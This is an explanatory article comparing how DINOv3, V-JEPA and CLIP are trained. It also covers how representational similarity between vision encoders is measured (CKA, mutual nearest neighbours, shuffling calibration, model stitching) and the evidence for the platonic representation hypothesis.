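# Do vision models trained in different ways learn the same representation? DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP compared

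## What are DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP, and how does each one learn?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a video clip into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can use to recognise objects, search a photo collection or steer a robot. An encoder's representation consists of the vectors it assigns to its inputs and how close together or far apart those vectors are. DINOv3 and V-JEPA, both from Meta, and CLIP, from OpenAI, are three prominent families of vision encoder. DINOv3 learns by matching different views of the same photograph, V-JEPA by predicting hidden parts of a video, and CLIP by pairing photographs with captions.

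These tasks don't obviously force the three families to learn the same representation. The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that their representations will converge anyway, because they all learn from the same world. Whether they do depends largely on the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, because it encourages an encoder to keep some information and allows it to discard other information.

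### From pixels to tokens

The current versions of all three families build on the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, so the network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, and the network adds to it a second vector that marks the patch's position.

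The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention gives every vector a weighted mix of all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The vector that comes out at a patch's place in the sequence is its patch token. It contains information about the patch's 16 × 16 pixels and about the rest of the image, which attention has mixed in to a degree determined by training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also placed a learned vector that belongs to no patch, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

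This design has very little knowledge of images built in. The network has to learn even which patches are neighbours, so the spatial order in its tokens comes largely from training. A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the model's size (L for Large) and the patch width in pixels (16). Base has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Large has 307 million and Huge has 632 million. V-JEPA cuts a video clip into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels that span two frames, so a 16-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels becomes 8 × 14 × 14, or 1,568, patch tokens.

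### DINOv3: matching views of one image

DINOv3 learns by self-distillation, which means training a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. In the recipe that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3*, describe, each photograph supplies two large crops and eight small ones. The network under training, the student, processes all ten. The copy, or teacher, processes only the large crops, and its weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A small head on top of the class token converts it into a probability distribution p over about 256,000 learned prototypes, which work like categories without names. For a pair of crops the loss is the cross-entropy

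L_DINO = − Σₖ p_teacher(k) · log p_student(k),

which is smallest when the two distributions agree. A crop that shows only a dog's ear has to yield the same distribution as a crop that shows the dog.

A second term, L_iBOT, works on patches. Training hides some patches of a large crop from the student, which then has to predict the teacher's output at those positions; the teacher sees the crop whole. A third, L_Koleo, spreads the vectors in a batch evenly through the available space, which works against the degenerate solution of giving every image the same vector. The main phase of training minimises

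L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_Koleo.

In long training runs, the image-level loss term came to dominate. Siméoni and colleagues found that after about 200,000 iterations, classification accuracy kept rising but segmentation (labelling every pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to) got worse. The patch tokens had become increasingly similar to the class token and no longer corresponded to specific places in the image.

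Their remedy is Gram anchoring. Let X be the table of an image's patch tokens, one per row, each scaled to length 1. The product XXᵀ, the Gram matrix, then holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The extra loss is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the summed squared difference between the student's similarities (S) and those of an earlier checkpoint (G) whose patch tokens were still in good order. The loss fixes the relations among the tokens and leaves the tokens free: rotating all of them together changes nothing in XXᵀ. Siméoni and colleagues switched it on after a million iterations. With the checkpoint's similarities computed from higher-resolution images, the segmentation score on the ADE20k benchmark rose from 50.3 to 55.7, and ImageNet classification accuracy barely moved, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

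The objective thus trains the two kinds of token to encode different information. The class token learns to encode what a fragment shares with the whole picture, such as the kind of object or scene, and can discard the fragment's position and size. The patch tokens have to keep local detail. Neither kind learns from motion, which photographs show only indirectly, or from captions, which would bias training towards things people have names for.

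### V-JEPA: predicting the hidden part of a clip

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. It learns by latent prediction, which means the network predicts the representation of hidden parts of an input, whereas an older line of methods predicted their pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduced the video version, V-JEPA. Training uses clips of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and hides large blocks that cover around 90% of the patches on average. Each block hides the same area in every frame, so the network cannot copy the answer from the next frame.

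The encoder E processes only the visible patches, x. A smaller network, the predictor P, receives the resulting tokens along with markers Δ for the positions of the hidden patches, y, and outputs a guess at the token for each. The targets come from a second encoder, Ē, whose weights are a running average of E's and which processes the whole clip. The loss is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, between guess and target:

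L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

Here sg, for stop-gradient, means that training does not adjust the target to make it easier to predict. Without these precautions, E could output the same vector for every input and bring the loss to zero. Bardes and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the precautions work. For a given E, the best possible predictor outputs the median of the target given E's output. The remaining error is the spread of the target around that median, and E can reduce it only by keeping more information about the clip. This argument assumes that the predictor stays close to its best. The hypothesis is that the slow average makes this possible by preventing the targets from changing too fast for the predictor to keep up. The slow average may not be essential, since *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) replaces it with a frozen teacher, trained beforehand, and gets better accuracy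 for the same computation.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the same loss but increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million samples and the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters. According to the paper, the objective is meant to discard unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. However, the loss does not explicitly separate motion from appearance (Adhikari, 2026, *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA*), so an encoder can lower it with any cue that helps prediction.

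V-JEPA 2 computes its loss only at hidden positions, so it doesn't directly train a visible patch's token to describe that patch. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) suspected that the visible tokens held global information instead, and tested this by adding a loss on them. With a ViT-L encoder, the ADE20k segmentation score rose from 22.2 to 33.8, but accuracy fell from 72.8% to 62.5% on Something-Something v2, a benchmark of actions that depend more on motion than on objects. Applying both losses at intermediate layers as well raised accuracy to 72.1% and the segmentation score to 38.6.

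### CLIP: matching images to captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text people write alongside images varies so much. They switched to an easier task, in which the network is given many images and captions and has to work out which belong together.

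An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item. For a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768), training computes the similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors times a learned scale factor. The image-text contrastive loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ) + log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(j, i) ) ].

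The first logarithm is the log-probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all N captions, and the second is the log-probability of picking the right image for caption i out of all N images. Minimising the loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes the other N² − N combinations apart. Google's variant, SigLIP, replaces the choice among N candidates with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and caption match, scored with a sigmoid (logistic) loss.

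CLIP's image encoder therefore has to keep whatever information distinguishes one caption from another. It can discard details that web captions often omit, such as the exact position of a cup on a table, the distance to a wall or the texture of a floor. It can also discard details that captions mention but that aren't needed to pick out the right one. If "dog" and "beach" already identify the right caption in the batch, also recording that the dog is to the left of the umbrella doesn't help. Training rewards information about motion only when a caption's verb describes it and a still image can show it.

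CLIP's loss also uses only a single vector for the whole image, so it trains patch tokens only through their contribution to that vector. This is probably one reason encoders of this type do less well on tasks that need local detail. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear layer on each model's frozen patch tokens to segment ADE20k images. SigLIP 2 scored 42.7 and DINOv3 scored 55.9, even though SigLIP 2 adds losses meant to improve its patch tokens.

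### The current versions

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe the most widely used modern descendant of CLIP; Xia and Liu (2026), in *L4 CLIP to SigLIP2*, a set of university lecture slides from September, still present it as the frontier model of its kind. On the video side, the list of JEPA models in *Human-JEPA* (2026), a paper from August, ends with V-JEPA 2.1. The developers' own papers give these figures:

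| Encoder | Training data | Parameters | Input in training | Text supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | about 1.7 billion images, mostly selected from 17 billion public Instagram images | 6.7 billion; smaller versions from 21 million | still images, 256 pixels, later up to 768 | none |
| V-JEPA 2 | 22 million samples: over 1 million hours of video, plus 1 million ImageNet images | 300 million to 1 billion | clips of 16 to 64 frames, up to 384 pixels | none |
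| V-JEPA 2.1 | 163 million samples: 142 million images, the rest video | 80 million to 2 billion | clips of 16 to 64 frames; images up to 512 pixels | none |
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | 86 million and 307 million (vision transformers) | still images, from 224 pixels | captions |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI: 10 billion images, 12 billion texts in 109 languages | 86 million to 1 billion | still images, 256 to 512 pixels | captions, plus a captioning task |

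"None" for DINOv3 refers to the encoder itself. Siméoni and colleagues later fitted a text encoder to it, with the DINOv3 weights frozen.

### Why a plain comparison cannot isolate the objective

The models differ in nearly every column of the table. If DINOv3 and CLIP represent a photograph differently, the cause may be the loss, but it could equally be the data, since DINOv3 learned from Instagram images and CLIP from captioned images on web pages. Captions also affected which images CLIP learned from, because Radford and colleagues collected image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, drawn largely from the vocabulary of English Wikipedia. The models vary in size and architecture too. The largest DINOv3 model has more than twenty times as many parameters as CLIP's largest vision transformer. The smaller DINOv3 models learned from the large one, which served as a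 fixed teacher, so a comparison with CLIP at matched size compares a distilled model with one trained from scratch.

Agreement between models is just as hard to interpret, because the DINO and V-JEPA families share training data. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 both trained on ImageNet, a labelled collection of about a million photographs, without using the labels. V-JEPA 2.1 trained on LVD-142M, the collection of 142 million images assembled for DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Siméoni and colleagues also used vectors from DINOv2 to sort DINOv3's training images into clusters. If V-JEPA 2.1 resembles DINOv2 more than V-JEPA 2 does, the shared images might be the reason, and researchers would need to rule that out before attributing the resemblance to convergence.

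The training objectives of these models overlap. DINOv3's masked-patch loss is a form of latent prediction, like V-JEPA's objective, and both models take their targets from a slowly averaged copy of the network being trained. SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction to its caption losses for the last fifth of training. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a single encoder trained to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM 3 at once. Older models with less mixed objectives are therefore often more informative for testing whether different training methods lead to the same representation.

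Bardes and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective by training the same ViT-L on the same 2 million videos, once to predict representations and once to predict pixels. With the encoders frozen, predicting representations gave 73.7% accuracy on Kinetics-400, where the objects in view often reveal the action, compared with 68.6% for predicting pixels. The gap was much smaller on Something-Something v2, at 66.2% against 66.0%. These scores don't show how similar the two representations are, since two encoders can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

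### The stand-ins

Much of the evidence on convergence concerns older or simpler relatives of the three encoders, and a result on a relative does not automatically carry over. Six of them recur:

- DINOv2 uses essentially DINOv3's losses without Gram anchoring, at up to 1.1 billion parameters and on 142 million images.
- SigLIP is the plain sigmoid version of CLIP, without SigLIP 2's additions; according to the model card in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), it learned from a mostly English part of WebLI.
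- MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides patches of an image and reconstructs their pixels.
- VideoMAE does the same with blocks of video.
- I-JEPA is the still-image forerunner of V-JEPA and predicts the representations of hidden image regions.
- The supervised ViT is the original vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, trained to name the category of each image, for instance on the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21k.

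### The question in its precise form

Whether the models learn the same representation depends on which aspect of the representation we compare, on which inputs and at which layer. Two encoders may both place two photographs of terriers close together but differ in how close they place a wolf. Their representations may also be similar for whole images but different for patches.

The models are also hard to compare because DINOv3 and CLIP take still images, while V-JEPA was built for video. V-JEPA 2 treats an image as a video of 16 identical frames, which suits it badly if its strength lies in motion. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) instead runs DINOv2 on each frame of a 16-frame video and gets a 16 × 16 × 16 grid of patch tokens. V-JEPA produces an 8 × 14 × 14 grid from the same video, so the tokens do not match one to one.

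A transformer has dozens of layers, and the last is not always the most informative. Mur-Labadia and colleagues had to supervise intermediate layers to get local information into the final ones. Even at the end of CLIP, researchers can take the image vector either before or after the linear map into the space it shares with text. A similarity score for "CLIP and V-JEPA" therefore compares one vector from each model on one set of inputs, and a different choice of vectors or inputs can change the score.

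## How can the representations of two encoders be compared?

Comparing two encoders starts with a set of n inputs, say 1,000 photographs, and one vector per photograph from each encoder. The vectors form two tables, X and Y, each with a row for every photograph and d columns, where d is the width of the representation. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to a single score. The same pair of representations can score 1 on one measure and 0.02 on another, and some measures give high scores even to unrelated tables.

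### Why the columns do not correspond

One table usually can't be subtracted from the other because their widths differ. The largest DINOv3 model has 4,096 numbers per token, and CLIP's largest vision transformer has 1,024. Even if the widths were equal, subtraction would not be very informative, because column 17 of X has no particular connection with column 17 of Y. The next layer of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Replacing x with xA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged. Many different sets of columns can therefore give the next layer the same result, and which set a network learns depends largely on its random starting weights.

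In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fed the intermediate vectors of one image classifier directly into the later layers of another, AlexNet. The combined network's error rate on ImageNet was above 99%, compared with 43% for AlexNet on its own.

Researchers compare the relations among inputs. If one encoder places two terriers close together and a truck far away, they check whether the other encoder does too. The individual dimensions of the two representations don't have to match, and rotating a whole representation changes none of these relations. The same is true of the patch tokens in DINOv3's Gram anchoring, which compares their pairwise similarities. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) also characterises a representation by its table of pairwise similarities, called its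 kernel, so the convergence it claims is between kernels.

### Which differences should count

Every measure ignores some changes to a representation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not every invertible linear map, even though the next layer can undo any such map. If the width is at least the number of images, and no row of X is a linear combination of the others, some invertible linear map turns X into any other table of the same kind. A measure that ignores all these maps then gives the same score whatever the encoder has learned, so it would be useless for comparing encoders of width 1,024 on 1,000 photographs.

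Such a measure also ignores how much variance each direction accounts for. Suppose that in one encoder the difference between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variance and background colour for very little, and that in another the reverse is true. Stretching and squeezing can turn one representation into the other, even though their distances and nearest neighbours are very different. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights agree on their high-variance directions, so the differences in variance between directions are probably not accidental.

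Mutual information, which measures how much one set of vectors reveals about the other, is unchanged even by non-linear invertible maps. Kornblith and colleagues considered it useless for comparing representations, because in a network that loses no information about its input, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, however differently the layers arrange the images.

### Centered kernel alignment

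Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the full tables of pairwise similarities. To compute the linear version, subtract from each column its mean, then form K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of the vectors for images i and j in the first encoder, and L holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

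CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator of the second form is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of X and every column of Y, so comparing similarities among images is equivalent to comparing every column of X with every column of Y. The score is 1 if one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no column of one is correlated with any column of the other.

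Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten copies of a small convolutional network, trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of canonical correlation analysis. The measures differed much less on transformers, where they all did reasonably well.

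CKA weights each direction by its variance, so a few high-variance directions can largely determine the score. Kornblith and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of two networks trained on a ten-class dataset and found that they shared only about ten dimensions, one per class. A high CKA may therefore mean that two encoders represent broad categories similarly but share little else. A variant of CKA replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls quickly with distance, which gives more weight to pairs of images with similar representations.

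### Mutual nearest neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, keeps only the neighbours. For each image i, find the k images whose vectors lie closest to its own in the first encoder, N_X(i), and in the second, N_Y(i). Then

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

With k = 5, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier might be photographs 4, 9, 12, 20 and 31 in the first encoder and 9, 12, 15, 31 and 40 in the second. The two lists have three photographs in common (9, 12 and 31), so the terrier photograph scores 3/5 = 0.6. The mKNN of the two encoders is the average of these scores over all the photographs.

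The order of the five neighbours and the distances to them make no difference. The cutoff is abrupt, so photograph 4 counts as a miss whether it ranks sixth or last in the second encoder.

mKNN and CKA can give very different scores for the same pair of encoders. For example, two encoders might each place six photographs of terriers, six of wolves and six of cars in three tight groups along a line. In the first encoder, the terriers are at 0, the wolves at 1 and the cars at 5. In the second, the terriers are at 0, the cars at 1 and the wolves at 5. With k = 5, the neighbours of every photograph are the other five in its group, so mKNN is 1. Linear CKA is only about 0.02, because the group closest to the terriers is the wolves in one encoder and the cars in the other. CKA can also be high when mKNN is low. If two encoders put tight groups of 100 photographs in the same places but arrange the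 photographs within each group independently, CKA is near 1, while mKNN with k = 10 is about 0.1.

In these cases, the better score depends on the purpose. The neighbours may matter more for image search, while the larger arrangement matters more for judging whether an encoder represents wolves as more like dogs than like cars. A hybrid called CKNNA computes a CKA-like score only over pairs of images that are near neighbours in both encoders.

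### Three other measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each encoder, it computes a dissimilarity between every pair of different images, such as one minus the correlation between their vectors. With n images, this gives a list of n(n − 1)/2 numbers per encoder, and the RSA score is the rank correlation between the two lists. Like CKA, RSA uses all pairs of images, but its score depends only on the order of their dissimilarities.

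Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one table as close as possible to the other:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖, where QᵀQ = I.

In this form it requires equal widths. Dividing the distance by ‖Y‖ and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a similarity score.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the correlations are often averaged into a single score. Two variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, reduce the influence of directions that account for little of the representation. Linear regression is related to CCA but works in one direction. It predicts X from Y, and the score is the share of X's variance that it explains. Predicting Y from X can give a different score.

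| Measure | Two representations count as the same if | Typical score for unrelated representations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | one is a rotated, uniformly rescaled copy of the other | about d/(n + d) |
| mKNN | every image has the same k nearest neighbours in both | k/(n − 1) |
| RSA | both put all pairs of images in the same order of dissimilarity | close to 0 |
| Procrustes | a rotation or reflection turns one into the other | rises with d/n |
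| CCA (average correlation) | an invertible linear map turns one into the other | highest near d = n |

All five give one number for a whole representation, which can't show which visual features two encoders share; sparse dictionaries address that.

### Agreement by chance

The last column of the table gives each measure's null baseline, the score that two unrelated representations get by chance. For mKNN, if the second encoder's neighbours are unrelated to the first's, each of the first encoder's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being one of the second's, so the expected share of common neighbours is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the encoders' widths.

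Linear CKA has a much higher baseline. Let every entry of X and Y be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and let both tables have width d. The similarity of an image with itself, Kᵢᵢ, is a sum of d squares and comes to about d. The similarity of two different images averages 0, with an average square of d. So:

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ≈ nd², and Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² ≈ nd² + n²d = nd(n + d);

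CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

When the width equals the number of images, two tables of pure noise score about 0.5. This score comes entirely from the diagonals of K and L, because every image is similar to itself in both encoders, whether or not the encoders agree.

For unequal widths, the baseline is roughly the geometric mean of the values for the two widths. For widths of 1,024 and 4,096, as in CLIP and the largest DINOv3 model, it is about 0.63 with 1,024 images but only about 0.04 with 50,000. The columns of a real encoder are correlated, so these figures are only a guide.

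In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) also found the problem in real data. They compared two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity made while they looked at the same pictures. Then they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain response to a different picture. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly with fMRI recordings and did not fall at all with MEG recordings. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonals and corrects the averages accordingly, dropped to zero after shuffling, as it should.

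CKA can be inflated even when two representations do resemble each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* for a simple model in which two representations share part of their signal and the rest is independent noise. For a fixed number of images, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared part is. They call this effect the width confounder. It complicates any study of convergence because larger models are usually wider, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations become no more alike.

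mKNN is much less exposed, since researchers choose k themselves and can hold it constant, whereas d comes with the model. RSA also stays close to zero for unrelated data. It leaves out the similarity of each image with itself, and a correlation has its zero point built in.

### The best of many layer pairs

The choice of layers can also inflate scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one encoder corresponds to which layer of another, so many compute a score for every pair and report the highest. Two encoders with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 24 layers each have 576. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and it tends to rise with the number of pairs.

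If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 576 about 3.1. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller. Gröger and colleagues showed that, even when the pairs are not independent, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ describes the spread of the chance scores.

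This depth confounder grows slowly and is small when the chance scores barely vary. But it adds to the effect of width. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the maximum is taken over scores that are already too high. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found clearly higher maximum CKA scores for 128-layer models than for two-layer models.

### Calibration by shuffling

Debiased CKA corrects one measure for one problem. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any similarity score and also handles the search over layers. Its basic operation is the one Murphy and colleagues used as a check: shuffle the rows of one table, so that the vector for a terrier in one encoder goes with the vector for, say, a bridge in the other. Shuffling leaves each encoder's vectors, widths and clusters exactly as they were and destroys only the correspondence between images.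 The steps are:

1. Compute the observed score, for example a CKA of 0.30.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate α, usually 0.05.
3. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and recompute the score. Repeat this K times; Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Put the observed score and the K shuffled scores in one list, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the entry at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles that is the 191st of 201 scores. Say it is 0.20.
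5. Rescale the observed score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If the result is negative, report 0.

The calibrated score is then

(0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

With a threshold of 0.02, which is more typical of mKNN, the same raw score of 0.30 would give 0.29. The procedure also yields a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the observed one. If no shuffled score reaches 0.30, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

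When the reported score is the highest of many layer pairs, the shuffled scores have to go through the same selection. Each shuffle applies one random order to all layers of the second encoder, recomputes every pair and keeps the maximum. The threshold comes from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best would still inflate the result.

In simulations with unrelated data, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, and calibrated CKA was close to debiased CKA, which supports both corrections. When applied to the evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis, calibration removed most of the upward trend in CKA with model size but not the trend in mKNN.

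The method assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but this is often false for video. Frames from one clip resemble each other, as do patch tokens from one image. Shuffling them individually breaks up these groups and makes the chance scores unrealistic, so the shuffle has to move whole groups, such as clips.

Calibration also sets only the zero point. CKA and mKNN still measure different things, so calibrated scores of 0.2 on each are not equivalent, and neither means that the encoders are "20% the same". A score above zero does not show that training produced the resemblance, because two encoders might both group photographs by overall brightness before training. Comparisons with untrained networks control for this. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks.

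### Stitching as a functional test

All the measures so far compare how vectors are arranged. Stitching tests whether one network can use another's vectors. Take the lower layers of network f and the upper layers of network g, freeze both, and train only a small map T between them, usually a linear one. The combined network is

h(x) = g_upper(T(f_lower(x))).

If h performs about as well as g did with its own lower layers, the two representations are compatible up to the map T.

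Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in the same experiments in which direct substitution had failed. With a trained map, the first layer of a network trained on photographs of places could replace AlexNet's first layer without raising the error, which stayed at 43%. When they replaced the first five layers, the error rose to 65%. It was 50% when the five layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, as AlexNet was. Early layers thus seemed largely interchangeable, and later ones more specific to the training data.

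Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether all good networks learn roughly the same thing. They stitched networks trained with labels to networks of the same architecture trained by self-supervision (without labels), and the error rose by at most about 5 percentage points. CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The error was much higher when the lower layers were untrained, so the map T alone can't explain the good results with trained networks.

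They listed several advantages of stitching over CKA. It ignores columns that the task does not need, and its result has a meaningful unit, the loss in accuracy. It can also show that one representation is better than another, because f may work in g when g does not work in f. Huh and colleagues later cited both stitching papers as early evidence of convergence.

*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that stitching results may mislead. In small networks, late layers of one network could be stitched into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, even though layers so far apart should do different things. The researchers suspected that the map was finding vectors that led to the right answers but differed from those the receiving layers normally get.

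Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, made the case much stronger by using networks known to rely on different information. One network classified images of digits by background colour and the other by the digit's shape. On images where both colour and shape indicated the class, the colour network's layers worked in the shape network at every depth. Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed the digits. They fed plain coloured patches into a network that had learned only grey digits and trained the map to assign each colour to a class. With this map, the network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the intact network on its own digits.

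They then removed the first network. For each class, they drew a random vector, generated noisy points around it and fed these into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 97% when they stitched the noise in before the third block of layers and 100% when they stitched it in later, although the intact network reaches only 76% on real images. They also passed photographs of ten kinds of object through the last layer of a network trained on birdsong.

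Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If the vectors form well-separated groups, a linear map can send each group to a region that the receiving network assigns to the right class, regardless of why the groups are separate. Accuracy fell when they increased the scatter around the random vectors, as this explanation predicts.

Stitching fails to tell the networks apart in the first colour-and-shape experiment, which follows the procedure of Bansal and colleagues. It also fails in the more extreme experiments, though there the map arguably learns a new task, which Bansal and colleagues never intended. Similarly, if CLIP and DINOv3 both separate dogs from cars, a stitch between them could succeed on that task even if one relied on texture and the other on outline. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training did not find.

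Part of the problem is how the map is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares two methods. One trains the map to make the final answers correct. The other, direct matching, trains it to reproduce the vectors that the receiving network would have computed itself. Direct matching leaves less room for shortcuts, but it can be too strict, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025), because it also penalises mismatches in directions that the later layers never use.

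Their own solution is to change the training images. For each real image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the first network gives it almost the same vector as the original. They train the map on these synthetic images, with the second network's responses as targets, and test it on real ones. Suppose the first network encodes only colour and the second relies on shape. The synthetic images then have the right colour but no recognisable digit, so the second network responds to them more or less arbitrarily, and the map learns nothing that works on real digits.

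Athanasiadis and colleagues found that this version did separate networks that rely on different cues. It also showed that ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) were less similar than earlier studies had reported. However, these networks were small convolutional classifiers with ten classes, much smaller than DINOv3 or V-JEPA and different in design.

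## Why might different training objectives lead to the same representation?

DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP minimise different losses, so any similarity between their representations needs an explanation. The best-known candidate is the platonic representation hypothesis. According to Huh and colleagues, networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different modalities (types of data, such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. In the hypothesis, training data correspond to the shadows, so a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" are two records of the same scene.

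The hypothesis claims that networks represent data more similarly as they get better, and that the representation they approach is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. In the extreme case of the first claim, which Bansal and colleagues had already called the Anna Karenina scenario, all successful networks represent the world in the same way. The name comes from Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Similarity scores can show that the first claim is true but can't establish the second on their own, because networks could also become alike by learning the same errors or the habits of the people who took the photographs.

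### Stronger vision models are more alike

The main evidence within vision is a comparison of 78 models:

| Number | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | vision transformers, from tiny to giant | classification of ImageNet-21k, MAE, DINO or CLIP; some with further training on ImageNet-12k |
| 11 | ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) | contrastive, on ImageNet, Places-365 or one of 9 synthetic image collections |
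| 49 | ResNet-18 (a smaller one) | contrastive, on part of ImageNet, Places-365 or one of 47 other collections, realistic and synthetic |
| 1 | ResNet-50 | none (random weights) |

Huh and colleagues tested each of the 78 models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). They trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen vectors and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and computed the average mKNN within each group, with k = 10, on 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. Chance agreement here is about 0.01.

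The more tasks the models in a group solved, the more similar their representations were. The representations of strong models formed a tight cluster, while those of weak models varied much more. Most other similarity measures ranked the pairs of models in much the same order. However, Huh and colleagues report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. They preferred mKNN partly because it ignores how similar a model's representations of unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

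This experiment varies training data more than training objectives. Sixty of the 78 models are contrastively trained ResNets that differ mainly in their training images. The comparison between objectives relies on the 17 transformers, which share an architecture and include CLIP but not V-JEPA or DINOv3.

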